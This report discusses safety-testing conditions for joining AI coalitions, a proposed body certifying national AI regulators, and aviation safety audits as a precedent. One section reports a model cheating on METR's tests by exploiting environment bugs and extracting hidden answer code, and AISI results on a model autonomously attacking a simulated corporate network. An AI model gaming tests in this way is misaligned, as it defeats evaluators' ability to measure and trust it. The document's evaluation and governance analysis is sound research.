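# Safety testing and evaluation commitments as entry terms for AI coalitions

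## What a testing condition asks of a state

An AI coalition is a limited group of states that cooperate on artificial intelligence and decide who may join. Its members might pool computing power, sell each other advanced chips or rely on one another's models. An entry term is something a state must do or show as a condition of joining. Since 2023, researchers and officials have proposed entry terms based on safety testing. Some would require a state to make companies test their most capable models before release. Others would require it to join the international network of government testing bodies, or to answer for the safety policies its companies publish. The proposals borrow from older regimes in which nuclear inspectors check what states do with enriched uranium and aviation authorities turn away flights from countries whose safety oversight lacks international certification.

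### The models and the risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, "general-purpose" meaning that a single system can write prose, produce software and answer scientific questions. Because that standard changes, rules need a way to identify which models meet it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, used training compute, the total calculation needed to build a model, and noted that regulators had settled on a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. He conceded that regulating by capability would be more direct. But governments often learn what a model can do only after training or release, whereas they can count compute in advance. Compute works as a proxy only while more of it keeps producing more capable models, which Belfield treated as an assumption.

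The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a largely Chinese writing group, instead defined frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold, and included the agents and robots that developers build on top of a model. A coalition using Belfield's threshold could overlook a dangerous model that was trained cheaply, while one using the capability definition would need a body to decide repeatedly which models count. Either definition covers few developers. Belfield thought international governance could concentrate on five to ten companies, so for most states a duty to test domestic developers would apply to no one when they joined.

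The severe risks at issue are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, major cyberattack, and loss of human control over an AI system. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) explained that would-be attackers often lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that written instructions leave out, and that a future model might supply it by helping them troubleshoot as they work. The models of 2024 were not much use for this. Testers at the research organisation RAND got answers that were inconsistent, inaccurate or easy to find online. O'Keefe also worried about losing control of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, because nobody can guarantee that known control methods will still work once agents are smarter than people.

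### What an evaluator does

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model for severe risks before its release or wide use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, did this for Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers the hacking part of this work.

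AISI began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Because each exercise tests one skill in isolation and a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines, AISI also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack the network, gave it access and a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and let it try ten times. It completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three attempts, the first model to do so. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6,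 averaged 16 steps.

AISI concluded from the scores that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. It did not draw a stronger conclusion because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer section, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI did not say whether Anthropic should release the model.

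The scores soon went out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* contains results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A duty to test "before release" therefore has to specify which version it covers and what change triggers a new test. Scores also depend on the token budget, and performance on the simulated networks was still rising at 100 million tokens. On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable across models, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Even under the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the set is close to useless for ranking the next model.

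### One model, three measurements

METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into a worse problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR calculates this from over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR got a usable estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes.

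GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
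|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a coalition required its members to hold back any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. That rule would allow the release of GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard method but not under the other two, although all three used the same set of runs. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, relying on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

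The judgement may well be right, but it would be hard to express as a number in a treaty. METR was also not fully independent of OpenAI, since it signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the published account. METR reported that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight.

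Government testers are trying to narrow such disagreements. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links government testing bodies. The guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, keep settings and scoring comparable, and draw out a model's best performance. It is written for third-party evaluators and does not bind states. Two companion pieces by Network members bear on entry terms. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to establish first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Canada's advises evaluators to be as open as possible about their methods but to withhold weapons-related and cyber test data, so a state judging another's results may not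 see all the evidence.

A coalition could require a competent evaluator to get sufficient access to a model and record a reasoned judgement before its release. This rule seems more durable than a required test score, which would probably be outdated within a year, but the coalition would have to trust the evaluator.

### The five parts of an entry term

Any entry term has five parts, and proposals that sound alike often differ in the later ones. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, a good worked example, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and deny advanced chips to states that stay outside the arrangement.

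1. The duty, or what the state must do. O'Keefe's members would ensure that any frontier system developed or deployed in their jurisdiction meets common safety standards, and he suggests starting with tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment.
2. The evidence that the state does it. Members would write the standards into domestic law, so the first evidence is a statute. Monitoring of the largest computing providers would help to show which companies the statute ought to reach.
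3. The judge of the evidence. O'Keefe names experts from a central organisation, as in nuclear inspection, and fellow members reviewing one another, as in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. He adds that the most powerful members would also do some checking of their own, through intelligence and diplomacy.
4. The timing, before or after admission. *Chips for Peace* would be open to most states willing to abide by the package, so most of the checking would come after they join. Belfield puts the check first, since a state without a certified regulatory regime could not import advanced chips at all.
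5. The consequence of failure. O'Keefe's is expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier hardware and software. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises another possibility, that states refuse to import AI from countries that lack certification.

A coalition's leverage over a state depends largely on whether the state has already joined. A state that wants to join has reason to change its laws, whereas expelling a member is disruptive and awkward for everybody. Expulsion would also affect members unequally. It would hurt a country that buys its chips abroad but would hardly worry the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. Most of the models that need testing also come from the United States.

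### Three kinds of condition

The most direct condition is that a state have a national law requiring testing. The nearest thing to a common political text is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on 21 September, a year and a half after the 2025 Paris summit had turned away from frontier risk. Its 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and governments for common standards and shared incident reporting. The text does not specify who would make the testing mandatory. The Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), noted that the call creates no binding regime and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it.

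Even where a law exists, a coalition has to decide whether it is the right kind. Belfield sets out a progression in which companies first hand over their own test results, independent bodies later run the tests, and regulators eventually refuse to authorise release until the evidence satisfies them. A testing condition could mean any of the three. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The coalition would have to decide whether those amount to testing, and whether laws in three US states can meet an obligation that applies to the whole country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves military systems out of its survey because AI statutes so often exempt them, most clearly the EU's AI Act. A state could therefore have an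 exemplary testing law and still build a frontier model for its armed forces that the law doesn't cover.

Membership of the Network is much easier to check, because there is a list: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership shows that a government takes part in joint work on measurement, but not whether any developer has to hand over a model. Requiring membership would also select different states than requiring a testing law. Only five of the ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore) had a leader among the original signatories of the September call. A coalition that used the list would let a body with a scientific purpose make part of its admission decisions.

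The remaining option is to make a state answerable for its developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Companies promised such policies at the 2024 Seoul summit. The evidence would resemble METR's finding on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which an outside evaluator judged a model against the company's own threshold. This option has the advantage that the rules already exist, but the company wrote them and can rewrite them. A government can also answer for a company's conduct only if it has legal power over the company. A state with no frontier developers would meet the condition without doing anything.

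### What a coalition gains and what it risks

The main benefit of a shared duty to test is a common minimum standard. O'Keefe worries that states competing for capital and talent will loosen their laws, although all of them would suffer if lax rules led to a catastrophe. A shared duty removes that temptation among members, and a developer cannot escape testing by moving from one member to another. It could still move to a non-member, which is why O'Keefe and Belfield both tie their schemes to the supply of chips. Testing also makes it easier to share models, because a government whose ministries or hospitals rely on a foreign model would want to know that someone competent has examined it. Under mutual recognition, a state accepts another's test results as its own and need not repeat the work. That requires comparable methods, which the GPT-5.6 Sol figures suggest evaluators do not yet have.

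But a demanding condition shrinks the coalition. The World Internet Conference reviewed public information on 24 countries and found most of them weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how risky systems are deployed. The review covers published arrangements rather than practice and is not meant as a ranking, but it suggests that many governments could pass a law well before they could enforce it. That encourages compliance only on paper, as does the temptation to go easy on national champions, which O'Keefe acknowledges. Well-equipped governments may struggle too. Taylor, who set up the American government's testing centre, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the capacity to check AI systems is falling further behind what they can do. *The case for United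 Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian, argues that most countries in Africa and the wider Global South use frontier models without producing them, and may still bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. A strict condition would shut these countries out and leave them no say in what gets tested, unless the coalition helped to pay for the capacity it demands or let them rely on another member's results.

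## The proposal to certify states rather than companies

A coalition that admits states based on their testing laws needs an organisation to judge those laws and the officials who apply them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a new International AI Organization (IAIO) to do this. It would certify states whose regulation of AI developers meets a common standard, and certified states would restrict AI trade with the rest. The scheme covers civilian AI and excludes systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Belfield's plan to deny advanced chips to states without a certified regime relies on the same kind of organisation.

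### Why the certificate goes to a state

Forestry schemes certify companies, with accredited auditors inspecting individual timber firms and following the wood through the supply chain. Trager and colleagues preferred to certify states, mainly because of secrecy. A thorough evaluation can require access to a model's internal parameters and training environment, and an inspector with that access could learn methods that rival companies and governments want. Some states appear to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, to obtain technological secrets. Under the IAIO, American officials would inspect American companies, Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, and international assessors would examine the officials.

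National regulators can also act faster. They can fine a company or withdraw its licence under domestic law, whereas the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics can delay a response.

A certificate for a regulator should also last longer than one for a model. AISI's test scores for Mythos Preview soon went out of date, but a competent regulator can test the next version too. But the certificate would not show whether any particular model is safe. A certified regulator could miss a dangerous model, and a careful company in an uncertified state would get no credit.

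### Setting the standard and judging the regulator

The IAIO would write its standards with national regulators, companies and academics, because a few companies hold much of the expertise. It would have to revise them often. The proposal uses 10^24 operations as its example of a training run large enough to need a licence, a hundredth of the threshold that Belfield later described. Revising that number requires knowing how efficient the best algorithms have become, which states with leading developers may not want to reveal. Trager and colleagues suggested copying the IAEA, whose director general and a few trusted staff receive private briefings on national intelligence. They said the IAIO could also consider a standard that a state recommends without giving its technical reasons, but conceded that this might persuade fewer governments.

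Assessors would then check whether a state has written the standards into law and whether it can reliably enforce them. Enforcement is harder to judge, and for this the proposal draws on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body. FATF members review one another in "mutual evaluations", which cover compliance with 40 recommendations and progress on 11 "immediate outcomes", the results a working system should produce. A country can therefore have the right laws and still be rated poorly. For AI, an outcome might be that regulators find unreported training runs, or that developers fix the dangers that tests uncover. Assessors would struggle to observe either in a country where nothing has gone wrong yet.

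FATF also publishes a "grey" and a "black" list of jurisdictions with weak controls. The Cayman Islands, an offshore financial centre, went on the grey list. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book on crypto and life after the nation state, relays Andrew Perkins's complaint that FATF held the islands to standards it did not ask of onshore countries, with "economy-wrecking" consequences. That is an accusation rather than an estimate, and the book is hostile to anti-money-laundering rules in general, so the case is better evidence that listing causes resentment than that it causes economic damage. The distinction matters because the IAIO would depend on states fearing exclusion.

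Trager and colleagues reported that the share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This suggests that reviews and lists together get governments to change their rules, though it does not show how much each contributes. It also shows little about crime, and they acknowledged that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess.

A certifier can also encourage bad laws. *Farewell to Westphalia* quotes Aakar Patel, who chairs the board of Amnesty International India, accusing the Indian government of using FATF's recommendations to tighten laws that it routinely misuses against critics. An IAIO would ask governments to license AI companies and data centres, and a government could abuse its licensing powers too. The IAIO's assessors would have to look at how officials use these powers as well as whether they exist.

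The proposal takes its division of labour from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The IMO audits its member states but cannot punish them. Other governments punish a country with poor oversight by detaining its ships or turning them away from port. Ships from compliant countries may also face expensive inspections and delays after dealing with a non-compliant country's ports, which puts pressure on its trading partners too.

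An IAIO certificate would last only as long as the state stayed in full compliance. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme needs much more detail, and one important gap is the procedure for withdrawing a certificate. The organisation would have to decide how serious a lapse must be to justify withdrawal, how long the state has to fix it, and who votes. It could add an intermediate stage modelled on FATF's two lists, with a public warning before trade stops. Without such a stage, assessors would probably hesitate to fail any large economy.

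### The two trade measures

Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. The rule would cover any AI that helped to develop a product, so it could block a drug or a car designed with a model from an uncertified state. Customs officers cannot tell from a shipment which model an engineer used. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists identifying components in AI supply chains as an unsolved problem. Trager and colleagues accepted that software is harder to control than physical goods.

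Certified states would not export chips and other AI inputs, and possibly models, to uncertified ones. Certification would not guarantee a state these exports. Existing export-control groups for weapons-related technology have a "no undercut" policy, which makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to get the same goods from another. Chips are physical objects made by a concentrated industry, so governments have a better chance of controlling them, although smuggling already weakens the controls on sales to Russia and China.

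Withholding models from uncertified countries is harder. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A ban on uncertified countries could be based on users' locations instead, but users can disguise their locations.

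In the basic version of the proposal, each certified state chooses whether to impose the restrictions. In the strong version, a state must write them into its own law to be certified. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, argued that the strong version reverses the usual collective-action problem. Governments normally have to coordinate to punish a rule-breaker, and each would rather leave the job to others, but under the strong version they would have to coordinate to stop punishing it. Trager and colleagues warned that if one key market left, others could follow, returning the scheme to its basic version or ending it.

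### An applicant's route to certification

Suppose a middle-income country applies. It has one start-up about to train a model above the compute threshold, a data centre with 5,000 advanced chips, and a digital ministry with nobody qualified to test a model.

The country would first need a law requiring three kinds of licence, for models, AI companies and data centres. To train and release the model, the start-up would have to file details of its training method, data and hardware in advance. The start-up or an outside evaluator would then assess the risks, and the regulator would control access to the released model, including by preventing unauthorised copying of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The start-up would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security, its compliance record and how it shares models. The data centre would need a licence because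 it has more than about 1,000 chips. It would have to account for all of them, turn away unlicensed AI companies, and report customers who train frontier models.

A testing duty achieves little if nothing happens when a model fails. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that laws differ on whether failing a test has consequences, and on whether a reporting duty specifies a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. The applicant's law should specify who receives the test results and by when, which changes to a model require a new test, and who can stop a release. It would also need penalties. Trager and colleagues wanted new liability rules alongside the licences.

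The country could ask the IAIO to monitor the start-up for it, while keeping the power to impose penalties. That would cost less than building an agency, and the IAIO could send experts to train local staff. This is a good solution for states with no testers. But when the IAIO certified the state, it would be relying partly on the work of the IAIO's own inspectors. The proposal has separate departments do the monitoring and the certifying, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

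Next, the assessors would want to know whether the country has any undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, relies on a single analysis showing that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That analysis does not establish the smallest facility that outsiders could detect. An undeclared data centre might be half that size and still five times the licensing threshold, so the assessors would depend heavily on the government's honesty.

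Under the strong version, the country must also stop importing AI from uncertified states. If its hospitals and ministries rely on models from an uncertified superpower, they would lose access to those models when the country joins. Membership then makes sense only after the country's main suppliers have joined, or if the IAIO allows a long transition.

### Would it work?

Existing organisations already judge national regulators, so one body could plausibly do the same for AI, but those organisations took a long time to learn how. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the financial regime as the product of thirty years of gradual work across more than 200 jurisdictions, with banks doing most of the monitoring. In AI, the closest equivalents to banks are cloud providers and data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that FATF's approach could harmonise rules such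 as customer identity checks by cloud providers without a formal treaty. An IAIO could probably assess those rules long before it could assess the quality of a regulator's tests for biological or cyber risks.

Large developer states are a bigger obstacle. Trager and colleagues expected them to accept review because their own officials would handle the sensitive inspections. They also suggested reserving seats on the governing board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. But they admitted that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on nuclear power or aviation. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier proposal for an organisation with the same initials, predicted that states would hesitate to delegate authority because it would reduce their sovereignty.

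The secrecy that makes the scheme acceptable also makes it harder to run. If American regulators can withhold whatever might help China, Chinese assessors may have too little evidence to judge them, and American assessors may face the same problem in China. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how each country would verify the other's domestic enforcement, and warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may arise before technical ones.

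*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that the current political climate does not suit ambitious global coordination, that the United States should concentrate on domestic governance, and that private bodies work across borders more easily than governments. Private bodies may have that advantage in writing standards, but they cannot ban imports, and the IAIO's influence comes mainly from trade.

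Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, thought that a very partial consensus on standards among a few major states would be enough to start. The full proposal recommended agreeing on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, noting that 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty of the international aviation body in about a month in 1944. *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by the legal scholar Jianyun Huang, gives a less encouraging precedent, the IAEA's statute, which took many years.

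Huang also questions how much influence a large market has. The EU's data-protection law changed practice worldwide because companies wanted access to European customers, but he finds that the AI Act has not yet had a similar effect. Governments also do not all want the same rules. At a meeting on AI security that France convened in November 2026, Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The IAIO would allow different approaches, but its assessors would have to decide whether they are equally good.

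### The trade-law question

Trager and colleagues argued that the trade restrictions would probably be lawful under World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, assuming those agreements apply to AI, which is debatable. The agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life and health if the restriction is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A separate exception covers essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules that follow international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

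The restrictions may still have to pass a "necessity test" that emerged from disputes over Korean beef imports and American limits on online gambling. The test covers the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure helps protect it, how severely the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues were confident that preventing AI disasters is important. They thought how much the restrictions contributed and whether an alternative existed would depend on their design, but that they would probably pass if they reduced the risks effectively.

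The import ban's weak point seems to be that importers could test individual models instead. If a company in an uncertified state submitted its model to AISI, which found nothing alarming, the ban would still exclude the model because of the home government's failings. That government could reasonably argue that importers should have accepted the test. Exempting individually tested models would make the ban easier to defend, but it would also reduce the pressure on the government to improve its regulator.

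The rule on products developed with AI is even more vulnerable. The exceptions usually apply to the finished product, and it is only arguable that they extend to production methods. A car designed with an uncertified model may be no more dangerous than any other. And if importers cannot trace which model the designers used, the ban does little for safety.

### What exists in 2026

Nobody has set up an IAIO, and no international body certifies states' AI regulators. In July 2026, 29 countries including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan signed an agreement to create a new intergovernmental organisation (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Its reported aims are to advance cooperation and make AI safe, fair and beneficial, and do not include certification.

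Interest in an oversight body has grown since then. The September call for control of frontier models raised the possibility of one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In October, around 400 scientists asked for a body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of security incidents (Report, 2026, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). The communiqué from the French meeting in November supports independent assessments and a public directory of non-sensitive results, but does not mention sanctions.

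Some material for judging states already exists. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* includes criteria for sorting countries into tiers by their rules for AI agents, and a question on whether a country's accreditation body belongs to an international mutual-recognition arrangement. However, it relies on public searches, whereas an IAIO would need to send people to question regulators.

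Governments already restrict chip exports, but they do not make sales depend on an international certificate for the buyer's AI regulator, and the import measure remains an idea. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. This condition would apply to AI companies, so it would not exclude a well-tested model because of its government, but it would also do less to make that government build a regulator.

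The United States, home to many of the leading developers, is still deciding what kind of AI regulator to create. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and government might soon agree on a model resembling FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. By late September, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the three companies were reportedly planning such a body themselves. If they succeed, an IAIO assessor would have to decide whether an authority the developers created can count as the national regulator.

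## Aviation safety audits as a model for judging testing capacity

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets safety standards for air travel, has audited national regulators since 1999, when it launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s. Its auditors examine how well a government supervises its airlines, airports and pilots, but leave inspecting them to the government. Trager and colleagues had this arrangement partly in mind when they designed their proposed International AI Organization.

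### Eight elements and 790 questions

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, sets out eight "critical elements" that a state needs in order to oversee aviation.

1. Primary legislation: an aviation law that suits the size of the industry and gives inspectors access to aircraft, staff and records.
2. Specific operating regulations: detailed rules that follow the international standards.
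3. State system and functions: an authority with defined duties, enough staff and enough money.
4. Qualified technical personnel: minimum qualifications for the staff who do safety work, and regular training.
5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information: the manuals, equipment and transport that inspectors need.
6. Licensing, certification, authorisation and approval: documented checks that people and companies meet the requirements before they start to operate.
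7. Surveillance: continuing inspection of licence holders, and of anybody who does safety work on the authority's behalf.
8. Resolution of safety issues: a system for getting problems fixed on time, by enforcement if necessary.

A government can satisfy much of the first five by passing laws, hiring people and writing manuals. To satisfy the last three, which ICAO calls "implementation", it has to put those laws, people and manuals to use.

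Auditors turn the elements into protocol questions. The edition they used through 2024 had 790. The questions cover eight areas, from pilot licensing to accident investigation. Each answer is satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. Questions on designing and manufacturing aircraft, for example, do not apply to a state without an aircraft industry. The burden of proof is on the state, so if auditors can't get enough evidence that it complies, they record a "finding" and mark the answer not satisfactory. To close a finding, the state has to correct every deficiency listed, and ICAO has to verify the evidence.

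The state's score, called effective implementation, is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of applicable questions. A state with 420 satisfactory answers to 600 applicable questions scores 70%. Every question has the same weight, so a missing deadline in the procedure for amending regulations lowers the score as much as a failure to inspect airlines. To compensate, ICAO also calculates one score for the three implementation elements alone and another for "priority" questions, which have a significant effect on operational safety.

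ICAO can also declare a significant safety concern, whatever the state's score. ICAO's *USOAP Results* explains that this means the state isn't supervising airlines or airports well enough to ensure that they meet the standards, not necessarily that any of them is unsafe. ICAO gives the detailed findings to all its member states, which decide for themselves whether to act. The public gets less detail, but anyone can look up a state's scores in each technical area and compare them with the world average.

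Since 2013 ICAO has described the programme as "continuous monitoring". It collects information from states through an online system and uses earlier results, traffic levels and progress on known problems to decide which states to visit. Besides full audits, it sends validation missions to check whether a state has fixed earlier findings, and it checks some paperwork remotely. Visits are rare. ICAO carried out almost 100 activities, including workshops, for its 193 members in the three years to the end of 2024. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 activities for 2025 and seven postponements. Auditors identified 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. A state's published score may reflect how its regulator performed several years ago. The official who runs the programme said that ICAO needs to explore time limits on old audit results, though it has not decided to adopt any.

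### Good laws, weak follow-up

ICAO reported in July 2026 that the world average reached 69% in 2025. Among the 159 states with enough data, the average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Most of that improvement came from the first five elements, which are easier to put on paper. Their scores rose by an average of 9.6 points over the decade, compared with 3.7 points for the three implementation elements.

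The same pattern appears between regions. These are the average scores at the end of 2024 on four of the eight elements, in per cent.

| ICAO region | Legislation | Qualified staff | Surveillance | Resolving safety issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5 | 67.3 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| Middle East | 83.7 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| South America | 78.3 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| North and Central America and Caribbean | 74.5 | 64.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
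| Asia and Pacific | 69.0 | 57.1 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5 | 59.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6 | 61.0 | 48.5 | 35.7 |

Western and Central Africa trails Europe by only two points on legislation but by 35 points on resolving safety issues. A coalition that admitted states based on their laws alone would see almost no difference between the two regions.

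ICAO found that states which adopted or adapted foreign regulations improved their legal scores, but 35% of these states had no comprehensive process for updating the rules when international standards changed. Borrowed AI rules would go out of date much faster than borrowed aviation rules.

### From a poor audit to lost routes

The pressure comes from governments that control access to large markets. ICAO itself does not close anyone's airspace. The two best-known systems belong to the United States and the European Union.

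The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses the regulators of countries whose airlines fly, or want to fly, to the United States. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, its inspectors consider the country's air law, the funding and structure of its aviation authority, the quality of its inspectors and its record of resolving safety issues, much as ICAO does. They pay special attention to how the authority oversees flights to the United States, and they try to judge whether the government has the political will to comply. A country that passes is in Category 1. If it falls to Category 2, its airlines may generally keep their existing US flights, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. American airlines must also stop selling seats on its airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

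The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. The European Commission can ban a single airline for its own failings, or every airline certified by a state whose regulator it does not trust. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, allowed the national carrier, Garuda, back in 2009, and lifted the last of the ban in 2018. The Commission thus exempted airlines it was satisfied with while keeping the ban on the rest for years, which is a precedent for exempting individually tested models from the import ban that Trager and colleagues proposed.

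Governments with much the same evidence about Thailand's aviation regulator reached different conclusions and acted on different timetables. After ICAO declared a significant safety concern about the regulator in 2015, Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 that December. The EU considered the same regulator and decided not to ban Thai airlines. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until 2025.

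An AI coalition would have to either write one penalty into its rules or let each member set its own. Members can act faster alone, but an applicant then cannot know what it would gain by passing the audit. Category 2 is an attractive model for the penalty because it stops growth without cutting off existing trade. A coalition could let a failing member keep its current chips and models but refuse it new ones, which would be a far easier decision than expulsion.

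### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

Two studies have found a relationship between states' compliance with international aviation standards and their airline fatality rates. In a master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, Spence (2013) found that ICAO members' fatality rates fell as compliance rose, and that the relationship was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, used negative binomial regression, which suits counts of events that are usually rare and occasionally large. They again found a relationship, but fatality rates were also associated with national income and population.

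These comparisons support using scores as an indicator of risk. They are weaker evidence that audits make flying safer, because a competent government is likely to have better-trained pilots and better-maintained airports as well as a better regulator.

Regional figures fit too, though they are crude. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reported 1.32 accidents per million flights worldwide in 2025. Africa's rate was 7.86, according to 256 Business News' *Africa's aviation safety improves in 2025*, and Africa also has the lowest scores on surveillance and on resolving safety issues. But the African rate is based on seven accidents and was 12.13 a year earlier, so a couple of accidents can change it a lot.

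IATA also runs a safety audit, which covers airlines rather than governments. In 2025, airlines on its registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. IATA has an interest in its audit looking effective, and careful airlines are probably more willing to sign up. The FAA still uses the audit when approving foreign airlines for shared flights, and the EU's safety agency uses it when authorising foreign operators.

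ICAO's evidence for its audit programme is a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. The chart applies the lowest annual fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999, before the audits, to later traffic and shows that fewer accidents actually occurred. This assumes that without the audits, flying would never have become safer than in its best year before 2000. That is hard to accept because aircraft and navigation equipment improved throughout the period, and ICAO itself credits technology and other measures along with the audits.

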